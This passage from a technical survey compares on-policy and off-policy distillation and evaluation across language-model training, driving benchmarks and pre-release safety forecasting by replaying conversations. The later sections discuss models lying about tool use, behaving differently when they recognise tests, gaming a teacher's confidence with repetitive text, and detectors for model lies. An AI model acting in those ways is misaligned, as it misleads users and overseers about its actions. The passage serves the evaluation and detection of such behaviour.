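Studies that compare the two sources often also change the training objective and other settings. To separate these effects, Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the text, the direction of KL and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Their students had about 1 billion parameters and their teachers about 8 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown puzzles with three numbers. They trained each student for 150 steps and repeated every combination three times.

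The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with the student's text and 73 per cent with the teacher's. With forward KL, the average stayed between 71 and 73 per cent for both sources and both learning rates, but with reverse KL it ranged from 35 to 72 per cent. Most of the loss of other abilities, which researchers often attribute to off-policy data, was also due to the learning rate. At the lower rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, while at the higher rate it fell by 11 to 14 points with either source.

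The difference between the two directions of KL comes from how each one corrects the student. Training adjusts a score for each token, and these scores determine the token's probability. The derivatives for a token v are:

Forward KL: π(v) − π⋆(v)

Reverse KL: π(v) × [ log( π(v) / π⋆(v) ) − KL(π ‖ π⋆) ]

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The derivative for that token is −0.899 with forward KL and −0.009 with reverse KL, so reverse KL corrects the omission about 100 times more weakly. The teacher's text is likely to contain more such tokens than the student's own text, which helps explain why reverse KL worked poorly on the teacher's text. Piskorz and colleagues also prove that a small change in the source changes the forward-KL correction by at most a proportionate amount. Reverse KL has no such limit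 unless the two models' probabilities are already fairly close.

They then tested sources between the two models and beyond them. The probability of each token in the text was proportional to

π(v)^((1 + λ)/2) × π⋆(v)^((1 − λ)/2)

Setting λ to −1 gives the teacher's text and setting it to 1 gives the student's. Values beyond these limits exaggerate what is distinctive about one of the models. On Countdown, students trained with forward KL scored above 80 per cent across the whole range of λ, and their scores varied by only 5.2 points at the lower learning rate. Students trained with reverse KL at that rate did well on text that leaned towards the student and poorly on text that leaned towards the teacher.

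On-policy data did help on a harder test, in which Piskorz and colleagues gave the Countdown students puzzles with four numbers. Accuracy was 10 to 15 per cent higher after training on text that leaned towards the student, with either direction of KL. This advantage did not reliably last through further training by reinforcement learning, and the students that had learned from the teacher's text achieved the best final results.

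The teacher's answers in the three main tasks averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which may be too short for errors to build up. In a further experiment on mathematics, the answers averaged 622 tokens. Scores rose from 53.1 per cent before training to between 53.3 and 59.0 per cent in every condition, and the student that learned from its own text with reverse KL scored highest. Growing errors would give on-policy data this kind of advantage, but the evidence is weak because Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once and reported the best test score it reached during training.

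### Stronger baselines on longer tasks

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) examined whether published advantages of on-policy distillation depended on weak off-policy baselines. They repeated the comparisons from papers on the methods Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. They chose a separate learning rate for each source and trained the off-policy students only on successful teacher episodes. The table gives scores in per cent.

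| Method and task | Published, teacher's episodes | Published, student's episodes | Repeated, teacher's episodes | Repeated, student's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD: mathematics, code and following instructions | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD: school mathematics | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| TCOD: household tasks in a text-based world | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD: mathematics with a programming tool | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

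On the household tasks, the gap between the on-policy and off-policy students fell from the published 34 points to 2.8 in Xie and colleagues' new version, and 2.8 points is about as large as the variation between training runs. The published gap was the largest for any task, and because household tasks take many steps, it could easily be mistaken for evidence of growing errors. In the new version, the off-policy student scored 65.7 per cent before any tuning. Xie and colleagues had to reconstruct that part of the training, and they trained the student on every action in the teacher's episodes. The standard software would have used only the last action, which may explain much of the difference from the published score. A better learning rate raised the score to 70.8, and using only successful episodes raised it to 75.2. Increasing the on-policy student's learning rate raised its score from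 the published 63.1 to 78.0.

The gap for school mathematics is also 2.8 points, but those runs varied by only about 1 point, so the advantage is probably real. In the other three comparisons, Xie and colleagues tuned the students on the same benchmarks they reported, which may have raised the scores for both sources.

Xie and colleagues' main study used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained several specialist teachers from the same starting point and then combined the teachers' skills in one student. One set of teachers covered mathematics, following instructions and database queries. The other covered household tasks, online shopping and database queries, all of which take several turns. They measured what percentage of the teachers' improvement each student recovered. For the largest model, four training methods recovered between 96.9 and 98.2 per cent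 on the first set and between 97.6 and 99.3 per cent on the second. Across all four models, the methods never differed by more than 4.6 points, and on-policy training had no consistent lead. On-policy training of the largest model used 15 to 23 times as much computing time as copying, not counting the time spent generating the teacher's episodes, which is only done once.

Each student could represent any one of its teachers, because all of them started from the same network. The results therefore agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. When a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned the three agent tasks from larger teachers, with 8 billion, copying recovered 99.3 per cent of their improvement and on-policy distillation only 73.3 per cent. This was less expected, because on-policy training should do better if larger teachers are harder to represent. Copying worked so well, though, that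 the student was evidently able to learn what these tasks required. But copying also weakened the student's other abilities more, lowering scores on unrelated benchmarks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.

In the software-repair study by Li, Qiang and colleagues, by contrast, DAgger beat copying for both students, and on-policy distillation alone beat it by a smaller margin. The copied episodes were all successful, so better filtering cannot explain DAgger's lead. The advantage may be larger on tasks that take many turns, such as software repair, than on household tasks or database queries. Xie and colleagues also cite work on agents in which students learned single tasks well from a teacher but did worse when they had to combine several.

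### Why theory does not explain the good results

To analyse when off-policy training can succeed, Xie and colleagues apply the √(KL/2) limit to success rates in an appendix. The KL can be the forward KL between whole episodes (L_off) or the reverse KL (L_on). They add a third quantity, L_mixed, which is the reverse KL when the student writes each response but all the earlier turns come from the teacher's episode. If an episode has at most K turns, then:

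difference in success rate ≤ √( min(L_off, L_on, K × L_mixed) / 2 )

The bounds for the two pure sources contain no extra factor for length, but the sums in them usually grow with it. To guarantee a success rate within 5 percentage points of the teacher's, L_off would have to be at most 0.005 for the whole episode, or an average of 0.00001 per token over 500 tokens. Two models are rarely that close, so the bound cannot explain the good results. It also does not apply directly to most of the losses in the experiments, because only the teacher's successful episodes were kept.

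The appendix also shows that if the two models' probabilities for every token at a given history are within a factor of 2 of each other, forward and reverse KL at that history are also within a factor of 2 of each other, so the direction of KL matters little. This condition fails if the optimal agent gives zero probability to actions that the learned agent can take.

### From training results to measurement

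These experiments compare sources of training data. They bear on measurement only because students trained to have low divergence on the teacher's text solved problems about as well, when they ran freely, as students trained on their own text. In those cases, small errors on the teacher's data did not grow seriously when the student ran freely. This is weaker evidence than a test of whether divergence on the teacher's data predicts performance for agents in general.

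The way Xie and colleagues selected their students weakens the evidence further. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point by having each student solve validation problems on its own, so they would have rejected a student that matched the teacher's recordings but behaved badly. The learning rate alone changed the validation score of students that copied the teacher by up to 11.3 points. A researcher who has only recordings cannot select agents this way.

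A low divergence on the student's own text can also be misleading. Early in one of Piskorz and colleagues' on-policy experiments, forward KL became very small while the student was writing incoherent text. The two models agreed closely because, at later positions in that text, both spread their predictions almost evenly over a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. The student later reached 37 per cent accuracy on science questions and 56 per cent on medical ones with a sampling setting that favours the most likely tokens. On a small set of science questions, its accuracy dropped sharply when it sampled from its unadjusted probabilities. The sampling setting is therefore part of the policy, and a measurement should use the same setting that the agent will use in practice.

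Large divergences can be just as uninformative about performance. Zhang and colleagues compared the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller student distilled from it, using 840 answers from each to competition mathematics problems. Based on answer lengths alone, the total variation between the two models was about 30 per cent or more. A bound based on total variation therefore could not rule out a 30-point gap in accuracy, although the actual gap was 5.5 points.

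In another experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, the teacher was told to reason in Spanish. Nearly all the students learned to do the same, except those trained on their own text with reverse KL, which mostly kept writing in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once an answer has begun in English, the teacher is also likely to continue it in English. The two models may therefore look similar on the student's own text, even though the teacher's recordings are in Spanish.

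## Whether the optimal agent is a usable standard in situations it would never reach

On-policy comparisons often depend, as in the Spanish experiment, on what the optimal or reference agent does in situations it would never reach by itself. A truly optimal agent may do anything there without losing reward. A reference agent, such as a teacher model, may perform badly there because the learner's mistakes are unfamiliar to it.

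### Optimal agents that differ only off the path

An optimal agent's choices in situations it never reaches cannot change its expected return from the start of the episode, so the definition of optimality does not specify them. On the 100-step path, the optimal agent heads back if someone places it off the path. An agent that took the correct action at every step on the path but always took a wrong one off it would also score 100 points in every episode, so it would be optimal too.

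The table shows how often each of the three learned agents disagrees with these two optimal agents, using the learned agent's own data.

| Learned agent's behaviour off the path | Disagreements with the optimal agent that heads back | Disagreements with the optimal agent that stays off | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers at the next step | 0.99 | 1.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 per cent chance of recovery per step | 8.4 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
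| Never recovers | 37 | 0.63 | 37 |

Using the optimal agent that would stay off the path as the standard reverses the ranking. The learned agent that never recovers looks best, because it agrees with the standard at every step after its first error. The one that recovers at once looks worst, because it disagrees when it leaves the path and again when it returns. Measuring on the optimal agents' own data avoids this problem, since both optimal agents produce the same episodes. Ties between equally good actions can still cause similar trouble on the path itself.

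### Why the optimal value function is unique

A distance based on reward avoids the problem. The optimal value of a state, V⋆, is the highest expected return that any policy can get from there. If the agent can observe the full state, a researcher can calculate V⋆ backwards from the end of the episode, where it is zero:

V⋆ₜ(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ reward for a in s + average of V⋆ₜ₊₁ at the next state ]

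Several actions may reach the maximum, but the maximum is a single number, so V⋆ is unique in every state, including those no optimal agent visits. An action's loss, V⋆ minus the quantity in brackets for that action, is therefore unique too.

In the path example, V⋆ equals the number of steps left whether the agent is on or off the path, because heading back also scores a point. Each wrong action therefore loses 1 point, and the losses add up to the regrets in the table.

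The researcher has to use V⋆, not the values of whichever optimal agent is available. The optimal agent that stays off the path once it has left has a value of zero off the path. Under its values, an error at the first step loses 100 points, and a return to the path at the second step gains 99. The total is still right, because the performance difference lemma holds whichever agent's values are used, but the separate terms are misleading. An optimal agent's advantages are guaranteed never to be above zero only if that agent is optimal in every state. Working backwards from the last step and choosing a maximising action in every state produces such an agent.

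When part of the state is hidden, the history can replace the state if the prior is known, as in the DeepMind bandits. V⋆ is then unique for every history that is possible under the prior. If the agent observes something impossible under the prior, its beliefs are undefined, and so is V⋆.

### Teachers on a student's mistakes

When a teacher model is the standard, researchers can test it by cutting off a student's answer partway through, having the teacher finish it, and checking the result. The share of correct results, or *completion accuracy*, estimates the teacher's value at the cutoff. A perfect solver could discard any faulty work and start again, so its completion accuracy would stay near 100 per cent as long as it had enough room left to write a solution.

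Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, ran this test on competition mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Completion accuracy fell as the student's text got longer. The fitted curve drops from about 70 per cent to about 48 per cent after 14,000 tokens. For a student that had already gone through on-policy distillation, the curve drops to about 31 per cent. The teacher's probability for its most likely next token also fell on the student's text, but stayed higher on the teacher's own text.

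Length may not be the cause, because a problem whose answer is still unfinished after 14,000 tokens is probably hard. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the effects of length and difficulty. The researchers took 150 correct and 150 incorrect answers from a student with 1.7 billion parameters. They had a teacher with 4 billion parameters finish each answer 16 times from the start and 16 times from each of seven later points.

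On the correct answers, completion accuracy never fell below 93 per cent. On the 85 incorrect answers to problems that the teacher solved at least half the time from scratch, it fell from 82 per cent at the start to 29 per cent at the last cut. The share of the teacher's attempts on these that ended in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 per cent. The student's mistakes therefore seem to matter much more than the length of its text. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also found a marked decline on incorrect answers and none on correct ones.

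The teacher may be treating the student's lines as evidence, much as in self-delusion, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

Yang and colleagues suspect the same fault, although they did not have the teacher finish any answers. Their student moved closer to its teacher without becoming more accurate. They trained it on 904 problems that it solved at most three quarters of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations that they counted, which would be unlikely by chance if the configurations were independent (p = 0.008). The same software raised a weaker student's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent, so a general programming error is unlikely.

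Yang and colleagues conclude that a teacher can reinforce a student's errors when most of the training text contains them. The evidence is indirect, because the successful experiment also used different models and easier problems. The configurations shared test problems, and one configuration's change in accuracy ranged from zero to a 20-point drop across three training runs.

Wang and colleagues describe a bias in both the teacher and the student, because each model's text is unfamiliar to the other. In their measurements, each model's predictions on the two kinds of text diverged as the text got longer.

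### What teachers can still do

A teacher that continues an answer badly may still be able to judge it. In the critique study, the teacher listed the errors in the student's incorrect answers without seeing the correct result. A third model, which had the correct result, confirmed 73 to 81 per cent of the listed errors. This share was about the same whether completion accuracy was below 20 per cent or above 80. It does not measure how many errors the teacher missed.

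In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often a teacher and a student finished correctly from the same point in student answers longer than 16,000 tokens. The teacher's lead shrank from 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens to 2 points after 16,000. But in a separate test with two teachers, the average of the teacher's log probability minus the student's still helped to tell correct student answers from incorrect ones. When one correct answer was paired with one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher average about three times in four.

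For agents that act over several turns, it matters whether the teacher takes over between actions or in the middle of one. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) used the same model as student and teacher but gave the teacher written guidance on the task. They chose student histories that contained an uncorrected error and had the teacher continue from them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, 80.2 per cent of actions were appropriate when the teacher wrote the whole action, but only 56.2 per cent were when the student had already written the reasoning and half of the command.

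The training results fit this pattern. Gao and colleagues trained three models on four tasks, including household chores and online shopping. Training on student histories gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task when the teacher wrote the actions, and the lowest in all 12 when the student wrote them. The comparison suggests that half-written actions cause much of the difficulty, though a teacher without special guidance might do less well with the student's histories.

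### Remedies

Liu and colleagues try to keep the student to text that the teacher can continue with high confidence. Where the student's prediction of the next token is uncertain, they compare its eight most likely choices by the probability the teacher would give to its own most likely token one step later. They reward the student for choices that make this probability higher. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on mathematics and programming tests from 45.8 to 48.4 per cent.

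The benefit depended on the length of the answers. For the smaller student, training with answers of up to 39,000 tokens raised scores on three mathematics competitions by 2.9 to 4.9 points compared with ordinary on-policy distillation. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, the method scored lower on all three. When Liu and colleagues made the reward ten times larger, the student began to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem, so high teacher confidence doesn't prove that the student's text is sound.

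Wang and colleagues have the student write an answer step by step, and they score each step using the teacher's probabilities. If a score falls below a threshold, their method goes back to just before the step where the scores dropped most sharply and has the teacher continue from there. The training example keeps the student's faulty text, adds a word such as "However", and then gives the teacher's correction.

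With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average score to 66.6 per cent, compared with 59.4 for the best alternative in the main experiment, which did not include standard on-policy distillation. With smaller models, it performed about as well as an improved version of on-policy distillation. Leaving out the return to an earlier point lowered the score on one competition from 34.2 to 30.8 per cent, which supports the claim that teachers give better corrections before a mistake than after it. But the method detects a mistake only if the teacher gives it a low probability.

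The critique study's method requires a known correct result, which the teacher uses to list the student's mistakes. The student then uses the list to rewrite its answer from the last mistake onward, and the teacher also sees the list when it scores the new text. Three quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher's completion accuracy was 67 per cent, compared with 14 per cent at the same point in the original answers. After training, the student averaged 54.7 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1 per cent for ordinary on-policy distillation.

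*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the distance instead. It uses reverse KL mainly on tokens to which the teacher gives at least as much probability as the student does. On the others, it often switches to forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens. Combined with training the student to continue the teacher's text, this raised the average score on three mathematics competitions from 46.8 to 49.9 per cent. The rule would be a poor filter for measurement, because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability and would keep passages where the student's errors have led the teacher to make errors too.

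*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) proposes training the teacher to reach correct solutions from the student's partial answers. Yang and colleagues offer no successful remedy. When they trained the student directly on correct solutions, its accuracy fell by 11.7 points in a single run, and on-policy distillation afterwards only restored it to its starting level.

### How a low divergence can mislead

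*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes faulty stretches of student text on which the teacher and student make nearly the same predictions, so the teacher provides little correction. The paper's training method stops an answer when reverse KL has stayed low for some time, which shortened the answers and improved the student's results.

Suppose a student and a teacher differ at only one token in a 1,000-token answer, where the student takes a wrong step with probability 0.5 and the teacher with probability 0.01. Neither model corrects the wrong step, so the student fails half of the problems and the teacher fails 1 in 100. Despite this gap, reverse KL averages only 0.0016 per token, because it is 1.61 at that token and zero at all the others.

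The problem is visible in the total KL over the answer, since a KL of 1.61 allows a gap of up to 90 percentage points in the success rate, but not in the mean per token or in a sample taken only from the later part of the answer. A better teacher, which tried to correct the wrong step at every later token, would disagree with the student for the rest of the answer, and the same student would have a much higher divergence. Researchers therefore cannot directly compare divergences from different teachers.

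Vague predictions from the teacher cause a different distortion. If the teacher spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, reverse KL equals log V minus the student's entropy, so it depends only on how confident the student is, not on whether it is right.

Even a teacher that usually solves the problem may barely favour a correction. At 132 points after a student's error, the critique study compared a passage that corrected the error with one that continued it. The teacher's log probability minus the student's was only 0.24 per token higher for the correction. It was 1.47 per token higher when the teacher was given the list of mistakes.

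A researcher can check for these problems by measuring completion accuracy at several points in a sample of the learned agent's answers. If accuracy falls sharply at some point, a low divergence after it is weak evidence of good behaviour. The falls are also useful because, by the performance difference lemma, the net fall in the teacher's value from the start of an answer to its final result equals, on average, the student's regret against that teacher. This remains true if the teacher follows mistakes, although the calculation may then attribute the whole loss to the first mistake. The method takes considerable computation, since the critique study's design requires 128 continuations for every answer.

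## Whether recorded data predict how an agent behaves when it runs freely

Researchers who distrust the reference agent's answers on unfamiliar histories can instead score the learned agent on recordings of the reference agent. They test whether these scores predict performance by scoring many agents on the same recordings, letting each one run freely, and comparing the results. Driving researchers have run this test repeatedly since 2018, and OpenAI has compared forecasts based on recorded conversations with how its models behaved after release.

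### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

In an *open-loop* test, a driving program plans what it would do from frames of a recorded human drive, but its plans do not affect the next frame. In a *closed-loop* test, the program drives, usually in a simulator, and its choices affect what it sees next. Open-loop data are therefore off-policy and closed-loop data on-policy. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives this difference as one of four reasons why the two scores disagree. The others are that open-loop scores often penalise reasonable alternatives to the human's choice, that recorded traffic does not react to the program, and that closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns plans into steering. A gap between the scores therefore does not by itself show that errors have grown.

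*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested 45 neural networks that steered a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. It compared each network's squared steering error on recordings of an automated expert with how often the network reached its destination in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between error and success had an absolute value of only 0.39.

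This figure was higher when the recordings included situations that a careful expert rarely reaches. It was 0.54 when noise disturbed the expert's steering, which added recoveries from small errors to the recordings. It was 0.77 when the data included side-facing cameras, whose views resemble what a car sees when it points the wrong way. With the original recordings, the best alternative measure of error reached 0.65.

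Average error can also hide a short but serious mistake. Two networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. Closed-loop measures are not perfectly correlated with each other either. Success rate had a correlation of 0.77 with distance driven between infractions, so error on side-camera data predicted success about as well as another closed-loop measure did.

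Error on recorded data predicted driving performance less well on harder roads. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 networks that controlled both speed and steering on routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Two error measures whose correlations had reached about 0.65 in the earlier study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Giving more weight to frames on which the network was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, or to 0.80 with an estimate of uncertainty that took more computation. On a small remote-controlled car, the weighted error was the best predictor in short staged scenes, but the unweighted error predicted the driving score better on longer routes.

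### Scoring the consequences of a plan

Two plans can be equally far from the human driver's path even though only one hits another car. *NAVSIM* (2024) therefore scores what happens when a plan is carried out in a simple simulation. The program plans four seconds of driving from one recorded frame, and the simulated car follows that plan while other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The score can fall to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road, and otherwise depends on progress, comfort and safety margins. It tracked closed-loop results better than an older open-loop score did, and the match improved further when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15. This suggests that a short plan is less informative about a long drive than about a short one.

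Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added situations that the human driver had not reached. Before testing any program, they generated camera views from positions around the place where the human was four seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side and at various distances along the road. The program plans once from the recorded frame and once from each generated view. Its score is then:

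score = s₀ × Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp( −dᵢ² / 2σ² )

Here s₀ is the score of the first plan, sᵢ is the score of the plan from view i, and dᵢ is the distance between view i and the first plan's endpoint. A smaller σ concentrates the weight on the nearest views. The method collects broad data, as the fourth view recommends, then gives more weight to situations the learned agent would probably have reached. Unlike importance weights, these weights depend on distance rather than probabilities, so they do not guarantee an unbiased average.

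Across 83 planning programs, the generated views raised the correlation with closed-loop results from 0.83 to 0.89. Average distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with closed-loop results. However, the closed-loop drives lasted only eight seconds, and the programs received exact information about their surroundings instead of camera images, so the comparison did not cover vision errors.

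Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 across eight programs. In seven programs, distance from the human's path was not reliably related to how well they drove. The paper reports the size of this second rank correlation as 0.36, but the scores it lists give 0.14.

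The clearest exception to the NAVSIM ranking was a cautious program called SafeDrive, which ranked third of eight on the recordings and fifth when it drove. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slowness. Driving slightly too slowly makes little difference over four seconds, but over a whole route the small delays can add up, so that the car misses a green light, falls behind and runs out of time.

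### Why programs with good scores fail at turns

The leading programs now have similar NAVSIM scores. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such programs can turn at a junction in HUGSIM, Odyssey and AlpaSim, three closed-loop simulators built from recordings of real drives. Six released programs passed an average of 36 per cent of the turns, while the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent. The table covers the four programs that also had a score on NAVSIM's second version, which includes the generated views. The plans of these four succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's own turns, even under a stricter rule.

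| Program | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, HUGSIM | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 68% | 33% | 9% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 54% | 38% | 13% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 42% | 13% | 19% |
| garage | 88.6 | 51% | 41% | 54% |

The NAVSIM ranking nearly matches the HUGSIM ranking and is the exact reverse of the AlpaSim ranking. Four programs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the developers' choice of benchmark probably explains part of the reversal. The developers of WA-JEPA and DrivoR report results on HUGSIM, while garage's developers report results on AlpaSim. Five programs in the study had developers who reported results on one of the three benchmarks. These programs passed an average of 64 per cent of turns on that benchmark and 36 per cent on the other two. A closed-loop score from one simulator is therefore also a weak guide to driving in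 another.

Gao and colleagues then looked at how the failures begin. At recorded positions inside AlpaSim junctions, garage's plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3 per cent of frames. When garage drove on from positions it had reached itself, the figure was 12 per cent. Errors therefore do grow in practice as theory allows, at least in these junctions.

Small heading errors seem to be the main problem. The researchers started with turns that three programs had passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Rotating it in the direction to which each program was more sensitive made 22 of 88 turns fail, whereas moving it sideways by 5 centimetres caused 1 failure in 176 runs. In 71 failed turns, they also corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. This fixed 36 turns, while a correction of the same size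 in a random direction fixed 3.

On Odyssey, four of the programs in the study passed 87 to 91 per cent of straight stretches but only 33 to 56 per cent of turns of similar length. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast at two junctions. Its program always reached the goal in open loop, but in closed loop it made 76 per cent of the intended progress when going straight and 45 per cent when turning right. An average over mostly straight road can therefore hide the errors that grow on turns.

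Gao and colleagues found that training a lane-keeping program on its own mistakes improved its performance. The program initially passed 19 per cent of AlpaSim turns. Training on human recordings raised this to 51 per cent, and a further stage with DAgger raised it to 76 per cent. When they left out the states that the program had reached itself, its pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower across the three simulators.

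They also pushed the car off course on purpose and trained the program to return. It then handled 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained for just as long without new data. However, it did not get better at the turns it drove by itself. Situations that researchers invent may therefore differ from the ones an agent gets itself into, which is a difficulty for the fourth view.

### When closed-loop tests mislead

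Closed-loop data can be partly off-policy too. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's standard controller can replace a learned agent's steering with steering towards the next point on the route, and that in some scenarios it did so in more than half of the frames. The car then reaches situations that the agent would not have reached alone, as in the versions of DAgger where the expert sometimes acts.

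Some disagreements between open-loop and closed-loop scores may come from faults in the closed-loop test. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that when they stopped the controller from interfering, the driving program UniAD's score on ten routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while another program, VAD, stayed at about 52. A program that ignored its cameras and followed the route at constant speed scored 48.6 with the standard controller. They also found that the benchmark's comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still.

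*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that recorded data predict how an agent behaves when it runs freely. Researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo trained networks of one design with different amounts of computation. With more computation, both the error on recordings and the number of failed 30-second simulated drives fell steadily. The researchers argue that earlier studies found a weaker relation between the two because the programs they compared also differed in design and training objective. However, the Waymo researchers had used separate closed-loop drives to adjust each network's balance between caution and progress, so the networks did not depend on recordings alone.

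Error on recordings is a less reliable guide to driving when the programs differ in design. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the program with the largest error on recordings also drove worst, but the program with the smallest error did not drive best. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that predict the movements of other road users. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and some networks with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters worked as well as the originals or better. Recordings therefore seem more useful for rejecting very poor programs, or for tracking one design as it grows, than for choosing between good programs of different designs.

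### Replayed conversations

A company preparing to release a new language model often has records of conversations with the previous one. OpenAI researchers wrote about evaluations based on such records in December 2025. A later study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tests how well such evaluations predict misbehaviour. The researchers cut each conversation just after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

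The new model writes the whole reply, so the reply is on-policy, but the earlier conversation is off-policy because it contains the previous model's replies and users' responses to them. One term in Xie and colleagues' bound combines on-policy and off-policy data in the same way.

Replaying one reply cannot show whether a bad answer early in a conversation makes the new model's later answers worse. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

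Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the later rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For one release, GPT-5.4, the rates listed in the paper give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that nothing has changed since the previous model. By the study's main measure of accuracy, replay was no better overall than assuming no change.

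Replay was more useful when behaviour did change. Eleven of the rates for GPT-5.4 differed from the previous model's by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay came closer than the no-change forecast for eight of them. Over three releases, there were 13 changes of that size in forbidden content, and replay predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, predicted the direction of 7.

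The researchers also measured how much the off-policy histories mattered. After GPT-5.4's release, they had it continue conversations recorded with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and conversations recorded with GPT-5.4 itself. Comparing these two sets of replies isolates the effect of the histories, while comparing the second set with GPT-5.4's real replies isolates the effect of differences between the test and real environments.

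The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect copy of it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, a fault in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Reweighting the histories could not have corrected this kind of error.

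The age of the conversations also matters. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent records. Both users' requests and the models writing the replies had changed since those conversations took place. Even so, outsiders can use public records to make rough forecasts without access to a company's data.

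Replaying real conversations has another advantage over using invented tests, because models rarely recognise the replays as tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of each group of traditional tests. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could therefore give misleading results on traditional tests, even if it wrote every reply itself.

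Replay is harder with agents that write software, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and the results depend on files and services that may since have changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, then gave a judge pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. With the basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated record in 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The original record helps less when the new model takes a very different route from the old one, and simulated records can look real but still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

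### Detectors for lies

Off-policy data raise a related problem for *detectors*, classifiers that flag unwanted behaviour in a model's output. Earlier lie detectors, which researchers had tested on synthetic examples or on models specially trained to deceive, often failed on new kinds of lie. One proposed explanation was that a detector trained on off-policy lies learns features absent from a model's own lies.

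Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting lies that models generated themselves. They asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for example by having it play a company's spokesperson. If the answers conflicted, another model judged whether the second answer was a lie. They trained detectors on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half.

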